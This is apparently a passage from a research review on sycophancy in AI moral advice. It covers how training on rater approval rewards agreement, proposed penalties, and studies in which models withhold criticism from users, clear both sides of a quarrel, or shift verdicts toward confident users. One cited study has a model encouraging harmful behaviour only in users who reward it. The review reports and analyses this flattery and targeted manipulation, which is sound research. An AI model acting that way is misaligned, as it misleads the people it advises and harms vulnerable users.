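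Other things being equal, a single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Training can amplify an effect this small. In the earlier example, a 56% preference for agreement would still raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 59% at β = 5.

Training on such preferences didn't increase every kind of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, and this reduced two of the three kinds they measured. But Claude 2 itself became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise arguments that users liked and to repeat users' mistakes. The covariance condition allows for mixed results, because answers that agree with the user may score higher on some prompts and answers that correct the user may score higher on others.

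How well a correction is written also affects its score. When Sharma and colleagues compared a persuasive endorsement of a misconception with a bare correction, Claude 2's reward model scored the endorsement higher 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether raters favour agreement when it is unwarranted. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues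 had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

Much of this was a preference for agreeing with people who were right. The datasets differed more on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, where the preference for agreement was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So raters don't always reward unwarranted moral agreement, but those in Chatbot Arena rewarded it more than agreement with valid factual claims (+14.2).

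Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score agreement above accuracy, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

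A second language model then drafted answers, and the same reward model chose among them using best-of-N. As N increased, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This is partly expected because the reward model had also sorted the prompts, but it shows that the tilt in its scores carried over to another model's answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

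Some of the measured tilt may come from tone. Shapira and colleagues instructed the model to support the user in one set of answers and correct them in the other, and they didn't control for length or warmth. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one asking for the system's favourite colour and suggesting blue. The experiment starts from existing reward models, so it doesn't test the first part of the theory, in which raters' bias produces the tilt.

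### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They look for the smallest change to ordinary training that would stop it from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. For a single prompt, the right penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) for the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average for its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary.

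In the mother's case, m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β, so the penalty is ln 1.5 however strong the training is. Subtracting it removes the advantage of answers that clear her, so training no longer favours either verdict and the model continues to clear her 30% of the time. The model keeps the other things it learned from raters, such as how to write clearly. But it also keeps the errors it made before this stage, because the penalty only restores the starting rate.

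A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps average agreement at its starting level, though agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They haven't tested either version. A developer would also need a program that detects agreement, and training might exploit that program's mistakes. For example, the program could miss the agreement in a reply that never says the mother was right but leaves out everything that counts against her.

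In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its output from that model's score. They tested this on requests for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Choosing the highest-scoring draft from a larger set made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary score, but less under the penalised one.

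### Why the penalty is hard to apply to moral questions

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive applies only when the user's belief is false. A developer can look up the answer to a factual question. To apply the penalty to the mother's question, someone would first have to decide whether she was at fault, which is what she asked the system to do. If the developer decided by majority vote, the penalty would discourage agreement with unpopular views, whether or not they are wrong.

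The developer could instead penalize agreement everywhere, but this can make correct answers less common. Suppose the mother was blameless, the starting model clears her 70% of the time, and raters have no preference between the two verdicts. With a penalty of ln 1.5 and β = 3, the trained model would clear her only 41% of the time. If raters instead recognised that she was blameless and preferred the correct verdict more than 60% of the time, their preference would outweigh the penalty, and training would still make the model more accurate.

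A blanket penalty therefore works best if raters reward warranted agreement much more than unwarranted agreement. The Chatbot Arena figures suggest the opposite. If the scores followed the same pattern, a penalty large enough to offset the preference for endorsing invalid moral claims would more than offset the preference for endorsing valid factual ones.

Papadatos and Freedman didn't limit their penalty to false beliefs. Their test shows that the system's feedback depended less on the user's opinion, but it doesn't show whether good poems still got the praise they deserved. Buchan checked for this kind of damage with another method, which adds a signal for disagreement directly to a model's internal activity. Agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. On matters of taste, agreement fell by 92% for one side of each question and 75% for the other. So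 a general push against agreement can reduce some kinds of agreement more than others, but it still reduces agreement with correct statements.

Such a push may also make a system worse at taking in new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often models adopted answers from a user and from a source that the prompt described as reliable. Half of the suggested answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Instructing models to resist users' mistakes also made them follow the reliable source less often.

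This matters for moral advice because users often supply facts that should change the verdict. If the mother adds that she had left dinner in the fridge, the system has good reason to move toward her view. The conflict may be partly avoidable. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model can't finish its reasoning, but not when it can.

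### Support for the user or the rater's own opinion?

Raters can favour agreement for two reasons, which lead to different kinds of bias. Some want the answer to support the user, even if they don't share the user's view. Others choose the answer that matches their own opinion, which favours the user only when rater and user agree.

Suppose 70% of raters think a 15-year-old can find their own dinner, and every rater chooses the answer that fits their opinion 80% of the time. The answer that sides with the mother then wins 62% of comparisons, whether she or her child wrote the prompt. A system trained on these choices will lean toward the mother in both cases, which is common slant. Raters who wanted to support the user would instead favour the mother when she asks and the child when the child asks, which would teach the system to tailor its verdict to whoever is asking.

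The distinction disappears when people rate answers to their own prompts. Mothers and teenagers who choose the answer that fits their own opinion will each side with their own group. If they still do this 80% of the time, the answer that agrees with the user wins 80% of the time in both groups, and the system learns to tailor its answers to the user even though no rater was trying to be supportive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that RLHF produces more sycophantic systems when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers.

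The existing evidence fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they showed by far the strongest preference for endorsing invalid moral claims. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, and across all claims Anthropic's data showed a slightly stronger preference for agreement than Chatbot Arena's. The GPT-4o update used thumbs-up clicks from people rating their own conversations, but OpenAI made other changes at the same time.

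Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users, who judged the replies to their own messages. On political questions, the model came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward this and to behave normally with everyone else, even when the first group made up only 2% of users. Training on approval can therefore teach a system to tailor its answers to particular users. But Williams and colleagues had no comparison group in which other raters judged the same conversations, so they couldn't show how much of the effect depended on users rating their own conversations.

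Using independent raters doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to agree. Sharma and colleagues asked people who hadn't written the prompts to choose between responses that endorsed a misconception and responses that corrected it, without letting them look anything up. The raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They may have held some of the mistaken beliefs themselves or been unable to tell which response was right.

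Training can reward agreement even when the raters have no opinions of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one language model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained another model using an AI judge that followed those instructions. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For all 20, training the model to promote the value made it agree inappropriately more often than training it to promote the opposite, by an average of 3 percentage points. Twenty values picked at random had no consistent effect. Replacing human raters with an AI judge can therefore remove the raters' preference for their own opinions but still leave a preference for supporting the user, if the developer's instructions reward it.

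## Do AI moral verdicts move with the person who is judging them?

If training on approval makes AI moral judges more likely to agree with their users, their verdicts should show it. Researchers can test for this without knowing how a company trained its system, by presenting the same quarrel in different ways and comparing the verdicts. Several groups have done this since 2025, and most found that verdicts move toward the user. But some models moved away from the user, and a verdict can move for reasons other than conformity.

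### What the incentive predicts

The economic models and the mathematics of training lead to four predictions:

- A system's verdict shifts toward the view its user states, even when the facts stay the same. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper suppresses more contrary evidence when its readers are surer of themselves, so the shift should grow with the user's confidence. The newspaper also suppresses its weakest evidence first, so close cases should shift most.
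- Both parties to a quarrel hear that they were right. The mother and her teenager each believe they were in the right, so a system that leans toward whoever is asking will lean in opposite directions.
- The shift is larger on questions whose answers are hard to check, because feedback is what makes honesty pay.
- A common slant, such as one toward parents, remains when no user's view is visible.

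A verdict may change for three reasons other than conformity. The system may judge the mother to be at fault but avoid telling her so out of politeness. It may also lack context. If her account leaves out her promise to cook, a system that clears her may be judging correctly on what it has read. Finally, the system may be making legitimate use of her testimony, since what she reports about the evening is evidence, and even her opinion may carry some weight.

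### The same story about a stranger and about the user

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from the Reddit forum on personal conflicts. In one condition, they asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", as if the narrator were a stranger. They worded this request in five ways and took the majority verdict. In the other, they sent the same post as a user's own message, with no instructions. GPT-4.1 then labelled whether each reply found any fault with the narrator, and its labels largely matched those of three people who checked a sample.

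One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk at college. The juror kept quiet and pushed the other jurors during deliberations, and the defendant got 18 years. A model called this conduct highly unethical and potentially illegal when it evaluated the juror as a stranger, but when the juror was the user, it mentioned only that jurors are expected to be impartial and that disclosing the connection might have been better.

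All seven models withheld criticism in this way. Llama 3.3 found fault with 175 of the 200 narrators when it treated them as strangers, but dropped the criticism in 81 of those cases (46.3%) when the narrator was the user. GPT-5 dropped it in 58 of 143 cases (40.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped it least often, in 52 of 188 cases (27.7%). (The counts here are new calculations from the published percentages.)

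Few verdicts moved the other way, from clearing the narrator to faulting them. When narrators the models had cleared as strangers were presented as the user instead, Llama faulted 1 of 25, GPT-5 2 of 57 and Claude none of 12. These groups are small, but if Claude had changed its verdicts at the same rate in both directions, it would have reversed about three of the 12. Differences in wording can't explain the pattern either. In the six models for which Li and colleagues report the figure, a single wording of the third-party request gave a different verdict from the majority only 3% to 12% of the time.

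### Withheld or reversed?

The third-party condition shows that a model can find fault with a story when someone asks it to. Both conditions gave the model the same text, with the same facts and testimony, so neither missing context nor the user's evidence can explain why the criticism disappeared.

A model's verdict on a supposed stranger doesn't establish what the model "really" thinks, because a request to evaluate someone's actions may itself invite criticism. Claude faulted 94% of the supposed strangers, while Qwen 2.5 faulted only 58% of the same people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) shows on a different task that an observer's viewpoint isn't neutral. Eight models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind, either by playing that person or by observing from outside. All eight were more likely as observers to predict that the argument would fail, including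 when it had succeeded.

The prompts also differed in that only the third-party one asked for an evaluation, so a reply that offered the user sympathy and practical advice but no verdict counted as finding no fault. Llama may have said nothing about fault to many of the 81 narrators it stopped criticising, rather than telling them they were blameless.

Li and colleagues' second dataset contained 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, with labels for agreement, partial agreement, disagreement and no stance. Models that had disagreed with a stranger's opinion almost never switched to full agreement when a user expressed it. Instead, Llama partially agreed with 46.8% of the opinions it had disagreed with, and GPT-5 took no stance on 17.6% of those it had disagreed with.

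Politeness explains this retreat better than a change of verdict does, but the result for the mother can be much the same. If she already believes she is blameless and the chatbot doesn't mention her fault, she will probably go on believing it. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper had to print one answer or the other, but a chatbot can also avoid a bad rating by not addressing the question.

Li and colleagues found that models withheld more critical judgments when told about the user's mood. The share withheld rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the user had recently been lonely, 10.3 points when distressed and 7.8 points when joyful. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase ranged from 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Recent loneliness has no bearing on whether someone acted wrongly, so the models weren't using it as evidence. Consideration for a vulnerable person would explain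 the effect of loneliness but not that of joy. Perhaps any mention of feelings makes a model treat the conversation as a request for support.

Emotional support and agreement don't always rise together, though. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgment and debate. Giving the models personal information about users made them more emotionally accommodating, but its effect on their independence of judgment depended on their role.

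Newer models may also withhold less. Isley and colleagues, whose test included Claude Sonnet 5, found that leading models assigned a person about as much fault when that person told the story as when a neutral third party did. All seven of Li and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier. But the two tests differ in too many ways to show whether the models improved or the gap appears mainly when a model can decline to give a verdict.

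### When both sides win

A two-sided test avoids the problem of silence by requiring a verdict. The test in *ELEPHANT*, from which Klem and Peters drew their pairs, covers 1,591 quarrels. GPT-4o wrote the second version of each, and eleven models had to label the narrator of every version as at fault or not at fault.

On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o, and 62% to 68% for five models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3.

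Gentzkow and Shapiro's model gives a rough idea of how often a concern for reputation could lead a system to clear both parties to a quarrel. Suppose exactly one party was at fault, both parties' accounts give the system the same evidence, and each party is 70% sure of being in the right. The system clears the party its evidence favours, and it also clears the other party whenever it suppresses that evidence. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, the system suppresses it, and so clears both parties, in about 21% of quarrels.

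The share rises with the parties' confidence but always stays below one half. If the evidence is right with probability π, the limit is 1 − 1/(2π), or 37.5% when π is 0.8 (also a new calculation). The reputation model could therefore produce GPT-5's rate, but not rates above 60%. Training on a fixed reward model has no such limit, so it could produce those higher rates, but they could also have causes unrelated to the user's approval.

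One possible cause is leniency. The test counts only the pairs in which a model clears both parties, so a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score of zero, and one that chose its verdicts by coin toss would score 25%. A model that seldom blames anyone will score badly even if its verdicts don't depend on who is asking.

*ELEPHANT* tested the effect of rewriting the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. GPT-4o's rate of clearing both parties fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3's barely changed, from 67% to 68%. GPT-4o's rate of emotionally validating both sides fell much more, from 69% of pairs to 29%. Emotional validation therefore depended heavily on whether the user was involved, but most of the double clearing didn't, which suggests that leniency or the influence of a one-sided account is important.

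Missing context also inflates the rates. In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out a man's insult to his daughter, for example, a model can clear him without contradicting its verdict on the original. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. After changing the prompts, Wang concluded that some of the sycophancy was genuine, particularly when the model was already uncertain. That fits the prediction that close cases shift most.

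The rates that Klem and Peters measured share this flaw, but their comparison between access modes doesn't, because each model judged the same pairs both ways. Like ChatGPT, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cleared both parties more often on their consumer websites than through the developer interface. Gemini's rate was 21% on the website and 11% through the interface, and Claude's was 38% and 22%. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, since three separate runs on the websites gave the same classification for 91% of pairs.

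Something in the consumer products must therefore affect the verdicts. Companies often add instructions to these products to make a chatbot warmer, and they want the approval of the people who use the websites. But Klem and Peters couldn't see what the companies had added. DeepSeek's rate was also much lower on its website, so a desire to please consumers can't be the whole explanation.

### How verdicts respond to the user's opinion

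*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) varies what the user says she believes, which neither test so far does. It adds a sentence to the end of 500 posts from the Reddit forum, giving an opinion for or against the post's writer that ranges from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". The story stays the same.

They score each of six models by

S = log₁₀[P(at fault | user blames the writer) / P(at fault | user clears the writer)],

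where each probability is the share of posts in which the model faults the writer. A score of zero means that the user's opinion makes no difference, and a negative score means that the model moves against it. Average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. If a model faults 20% of writers when the user clears them, a score of 0.13 means that it faults 27% when the user blames them, and a score of 0.52 means that it faults 66%.

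The AI models generally shifted more when the user sounded surer, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts. When the user told Mistral to "consider" that the writer was at fault, its score rose from 0.27 with tentative wording to 0.64 with certain wording. Politeness can't easily explain this, because the user is judging someone else's behaviour, and the model can disagree without accusing her of misconduct.

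Bhalla and Gligorić go a little too far in arguing that, because the added sentence contains no new facts, any shift must be a response to social pressure. A second reader's opinion is some evidence about a close case, and a confident opinion may deserve more weight than a tentative one. A model that was 55% sure the writer was blameless could reasonably change its verdict after hearing that a careful reader disagreed. The test measures how much weight models give to an opinion, but doesn't establish whether that weight is justified. The commands may also have worked partly as instructions about which answer to give.

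A person's confidence in her own innocence is different, since nearly everyone in a quarrel has it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which such confidence backfired. When the researchers replaced a narrator's closing question about whether she was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming her. This is a single illustrative case, but it is evidence against conformity. The models may have taken her lack of self-doubt as evidence about her character, as a human reader might. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* also reports that strongly positive prompting produced weak or negative sycophancy.

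Agreeing with a user's stated view can also differ from giving her what she wants. In an example from Cheng (2025), a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that she didn't. The reply contradicts her stated belief but may be exactly what she hoped to hear. A test that measures only agreement with stated views would count this reply as independent.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved against the user on debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. Its average score was −0.06, which fell to −0.35 when the user sounded certain. The model may have been over-correcting for pressure. But the test allowed only one-word answers. After a user has written "It is certainly not the case", "yes" could mean either "yes, games make children smarter" or "yes, you're right". If the model sometimes used "yes" in the second sense, the test recorded agreement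 as opposition.

On the same questions, telling models "Do not be sycophantic" had unpredictable effects. It made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more, but pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 toward disagreeing with them. A system that disagrees to seem independent is still letting the user's opinion affect its verdict.

### Which views do models resist?

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked whether models yield to some opinions more readily than others. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm. They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a different position.

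When the argued position was within two points of the model's own, the model's average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way toward it. When the position was four or more points away, the answer moved only 7% to 24% of the way. Wang and Koch compare this with people, who tend to accept views close to their own and reject distant ones.

The absolute shifts differed less than these percentages suggest. Moving 30% to 50% of the way across a two-point gap is a shift of 0.6 to 1 point, while moving 7% to 24% across a five-point gap is a shift of 0.35 to 1.2 points. Conlon and Schwardmann's model of slanted advice would produce roughly this pattern, because the chatbot in it leans toward the user by a fixed amount. The smaller percentages for distant views could therefore reflect a lean of limited size rather than resistance to those views. The pattern could also be a reasonable response to the arguments,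 because every position came with one.

A second experiment left out the arguments and varied only who was said to hold the position. The researchers presented a position the model had not preferred as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then favoured that position over its original answer 91% of the time when it was supposedly its own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The user's view had more influence than another AI's, as conformity predicts, but consistency with the model's own supposed past answer had a larger effect. In the five newer models, the gap between the model's own supposed answer and the user's was at most 28 percentage points.

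Simple conformity also doesn't explain a result from a test of group pressure, in which a model gave its answer, heard from three other copies of itself and then answered again. GPT-4o became more confident in its original answer when one copy supported it and two opposed it than when all three supported it. Because the discussions were among copies, the result is weak evidence about how models respond to users, but it shows that they don't simply add up the opinions around them.

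### Disagreement without new evidence

A user can also push back after hearing a verdict. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, showed 13 models images of people's behaviour and asked whether it was morally wrong. They then disagreed with every answer without giving new evidence. Across two sets of images, models with downloadable weights reversed an average of 34% and 43% of their verdicts, while proprietary models reversed 7% and 16%.

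Many models didn't simply defer to the user, since whether they gave way depended on the answer they had started with. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed about a fifth of its "not wrong" verdicts to "wrong" on one set of images but never changed a verdict the other way, so disagreement seems to have made it stricter rather than more agreeable.

Relative to its initial verdicts, LLaVA-v1.6 also moved more readily toward condemnation. In one set of images, it reversed all of its "not wrong" verdicts and about a third of its "wrong" ones. Rabby and colleagues report the opposite tendency because the model made more changes toward "not wrong" than toward "wrong", but it had initially called 89% of the images in that set wrong and so had far more of those verdicts to change.

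The highest reversal rate in the study, 73%, came from the small model Qwen2-VL-2B on the other set of images. After the user disagreed, it called every image wrong. That reversed its verdict on the 73% it had first called acceptable but not on the other 27%, even though the user had disagreed with those too. Because the model gave the same answer for every image, its reversals don't show deference to the user.

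This study did not count it as a reversal when a model stopped giving a definite verdict, whereas Li and colleagues counted such a retreat as withholding criticism. GPT-4o reversed only 2.5% of its verdicts on one set of images, one of the lowest rates in the study. But the share of images on which it gave no definite verdict rose from 22% to 45% after the user disagreed. So whether GPT-4o looks firm or evasive depends largely on how researchers classify a refusal to decide.

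### Are verdicts more flexible when nobody can check them?

The evidence supports the predictions that AI verdicts often move toward a user's stated view and that AI judges often tell both parties they were right, but it doesn't show how much of either is conformity. No one has properly tested the prediction that verdicts shift more on questions that are harder to check.

Wang and Koch repeated their experiment with 17 factual questions and four models, and the effect of distance largely disappeared. Qwen-3.7-Max, which had moved readily toward nearby moral views, didn't move toward the suggested factual answers at all.

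But the researchers used only factual questions on which the models already leaned clearly toward the correct answer. That initial lean may be why a model's answer stays the same, whether or not its user could look it up. The same problem affects Buchan's comparison of plain falsehoods with matters of taste.

Bhalla and Gligorić found larger shifts when models chose the better of two long answers than when they judged the Reddit quarrels. Mistral's average score was 1.35 for choosing answers and 0.52 for judging quarrels. However, neither task has an answer that the user could easily verify. The 1.35 average also includes one wording on which Mistral scored 5.97, close to the maximum of 6, because it almost never chose the first answer after the user had argued against it. One extreme score can distort an average of logarithms, so the two averages are hard to compare.

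A better test would compare questions that the model is equally sure about but that differ in how easily the user can find out the truth. For example, one user might ask whether a text message contained a promise, and another might ask whether breaking that promise was wrong. If the model is 80% sure of both answers and each user states the opposite view, the incentive should lead to a larger shift on the moral question. None of these studies made that comparison.

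### Why a common slant leaves no trace

All of these tests change something about the user and look for a change in the verdict, so they cannot detect a slant that is the same for every user.

Suppose verdicts are scored from 0, which fully favours the teenager, to 100, which fully favours the mother. Let v be the score that the evidence supports, c the common slant toward parents, and t the amount by which the system tailors its verdict to the person asking. The mother then receives v + c + t and the teenager receives v + c − t. If their scores are 75 and 55, the difference of 20 is 2t, so t is 10. The average of 65 is v + c, but we can't determine v and c separately from these scores. The evidence might support 65 with no common slant, or 50 with a slant of 15.

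Removing the user's view doesn't help either, because a verdict about a stranger still contains v + c.

Li and colleagues' third-party verdicts show that models can judge very differently when no user is involved. Claude faulted 94% of the narrators and Qwen 58%, so they disagreed about at least 36% of the posts. If each post has one correct verdict, at least one of the models was wrong about 18% or more of them. But the figures don't show which model was wrong, or whether its errors leaned toward what its raters believed. To find out, researchers would need to know what the raters believed and have a standard for the correct verdict that came from neither the raters nor the model.

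## What can stand in for the truth when a moral verdict cannot be checked?

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an advisor becomes honest once its audience is likely enough to learn the correct answer. People rarely learn the correct answer to a moral question. Nothing that happens after the mother's evening out settles whether she was at fault. Her child may forgive her or sulk for a week, and she may find the text message in which she promised to cook. These facts are relevant to the verdict, but she still has to judge what they imply.

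Moral feedback is also scarce because the person who rates the answer is often not the person who was wronged. The teenager, for example, never sees the reply that said the mother was not at fault, and so cannot rate it.

Developers therefore have to reward something other than being right. Whether a substitute helps depends on how well a system could score on it just by agreeing with its raters.

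### Cases that everyone agrees on

A developer can test an AI moral judge on cases with a widely accepted answer, such as whether it is wrong to beat a child for spilling milk. Such tests will catch a system that is incompetent or has no regard for others. They are much worse at catching a system that conforms to its raters' prior beliefs, because those beliefs usually include the accepted answer.

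Imagine 100 cases in which raters lean clearly toward one verdict. They are right in 90 and wrong in 10, but nobody knows which 10. One system always gives the raters' verdict, another is always right, and a third ignores the raters and is right 85% of the time on every kind of case. Their expected scores depend on which cases the test includes and what it counts as correct:

| Test | Conformist | Perfect judge | Independent judge, right 85% of the time |
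|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 cases where raters are right | 90 | 90 | 76.5 |
| All 100, scored against the raters' verdict | 100 | 90 | 78 |
| All 100, scored against the truth | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| The 10 cases where raters are wrong, scored against the truth | 0 | 10 | 8.5 |

The conformist and the perfect judge give the same verdicts on the 90 cases. If the test includes all 100 and uses the raters' verdicts as its answer key, the perfect judge loses 10 points on the cases where the raters are wrong. Dropping disputed cases doesn't solve this, because a mistake that nearly everyone makes causes little dispute.

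Even with a perfect answer key, the conformist beats the independent judge by 90 to 85. But the conformist only tells the raters what they already believe, while the independent judge corrects most of their mistakes. A developer who wants a system that can correct people would need to give extra weight to the 10 cases the raters get wrong, but finding those cases requires the moral knowledge that the test was supposed to replace.

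Cases with an accepted answer are more useful for detecting tailoring. If the user in the story defends the beating, a system that shifts toward its user will depart from that answer, but a system with a common slant will still pass.

### Asking again later

Raters discover some of their mistakes when they learn more, so a developer could wait to ask for their rating until the advice has had its effects.

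*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this idea. Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too hopeful. For example, a customer who hasn't yet unpacked a television may give an excellent rating to the shopping chatbot that falsely claimed it had 8K resolution. In *RLHS*, a language model simulates what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet their needs. The rater, usually also a language model, sees this simulated outcome before judging the advice.

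The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't get a better outcome by exaggerating, so training no longer rewards exaggeration.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped with either one trained on immediate ratings or one trained with hindsight. Just after deciding, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Buyers could also return the product, and the regret rate was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the first.

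The training covered only shopping, and the benefit of hindsight carried over only weakly to sycophancy. On a general test of how often a model adapts to users' preferences, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

Simulated hindsight also depends on the simulator. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies models that describe possible outcomes in words and give each a probability. Training such a model on comparisons, with the same formula that reward models use, moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred. Training on actual outcomes moved at most 1.4 points. Using raters' comparisons to improve the simulator could therefore damage the part of the method that is meant to be independent of raters.

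Collecting ratings after a real delay takes longer but avoids this problem. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations at the time and again when a related email arrived. The study collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 pairs, lowering it in 32. One participant had relied on a chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another said that the repeated surveys had made the chatbot's habit of affirming everything more noticeable.

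This is weak evidence about moral advice, because most of the conversations were about homework and only a few were about relationships. Of the five changes measured, only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only just. But the result suggests that people revise their ratings for reasons that an immediate rating doesn't capture.

### What hindsight can reveal about a moral mistake

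Hindsight is most useful when a moral mistake rests on a factual one. The mother may learn that her child, who she assumed had money for a takeaway, went to bed hungry. Or a chatbot may have assured someone that a friend wouldn't mind a broken promise, when the friend turns out to mind very much. A rating that the mother gives after talking to her child should also be closer to her reflective judgment.

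It helps far less when people have the facts but weigh them badly. Someone who secretly reads a partner's messages and finds nothing suspicious may feel relieved and give a high rating to the chatbot that approved of it, even though the pleasant outcome doesn't make the snooping right. Someone who does a friend a favour for good reasons may see it go wrong and blame advice that was sound when it was given. And harm to someone the rater never hears from won't affect the later rating.

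Delayed judgments can improve the incentive without being very reliable, though. Suppose the mother is 70% sure she was blameless and thinks the system is equally likely to be well informed or poorly informed. A well-informed system is always right, while a poorly informed one has evidence that is right 80% of the time. She rates the system only after reflecting on what happened. Reflection never persuades a blameless person that she was at fault, but it does persuade some of those who were.

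In a new calculation based on Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a poorly informed system with evidence against a user earns a better rating on average by reporting that evidence if at least about 22% of users who were at fault stop excusing themselves. The threshold rises to about 31% if the system starts from the user's prior instead of an open mind. In both cases, honesty would still earn the better average rating even if most people at fault went on excusing themselves.

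That result holds only if reflection never changes minds in the wrong direction. If the mother changes her mind because her friends all think parents deserve a night out, the later rating still rewards agreement with her opinion, just one she formed a few days later.

### When the advice decides what people find out

In Liang and colleagues' shopping test, people who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot had talked them out of a good product, they never found out. Advice can therefore affect how likely people are to discover that it was wrong, as in the earlier model of experts who avoid recommending risky actions.

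Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, analyse cases in which the audience learns more when it believes one answer than when it believes the other. When a film critic praises a film, people see it and find out whether she was right. If she pans it, they stay at home and don't find out. Similarly, a referee who rejects a research paper can keep it obscure, so nobody questions the rejection.

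A new calculation from the model shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose readers think there is a 40% chance that a film by an unknown director is good. Half of all critics are strong and judge films correctly 95% of the time, while the rest are right 65% of the time. One critic doesn't know which kind she is. She liked the film, so she is 73% sure that it is good.

Suppose a critic thinks a film is good. If she praises it, people will see it and judge whether she was right. They will then put the chance that she is a strong critic at 0.59 if she was right and 0.13 if she was wrong, which averages about 0.47 by her own estimate. If she pans it, nobody goes. Readers who trust her to be honest conclude that the film is probably bad and that she probably judged it correctly, so they put the chance that she is a strong critic at about 0.53. She can therefore expect a better reputation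 from panning the film, even though she thinks it is good.

If readers always learned whether a film was good, a critic could be honest whenever they put the chance of it being good between 20% and 80%. When a bad review keeps them from finding out, she can be honest only if they put that chance between 50% and 80%. She therefore can't credibly recommend a film that readers already think is probably bad.

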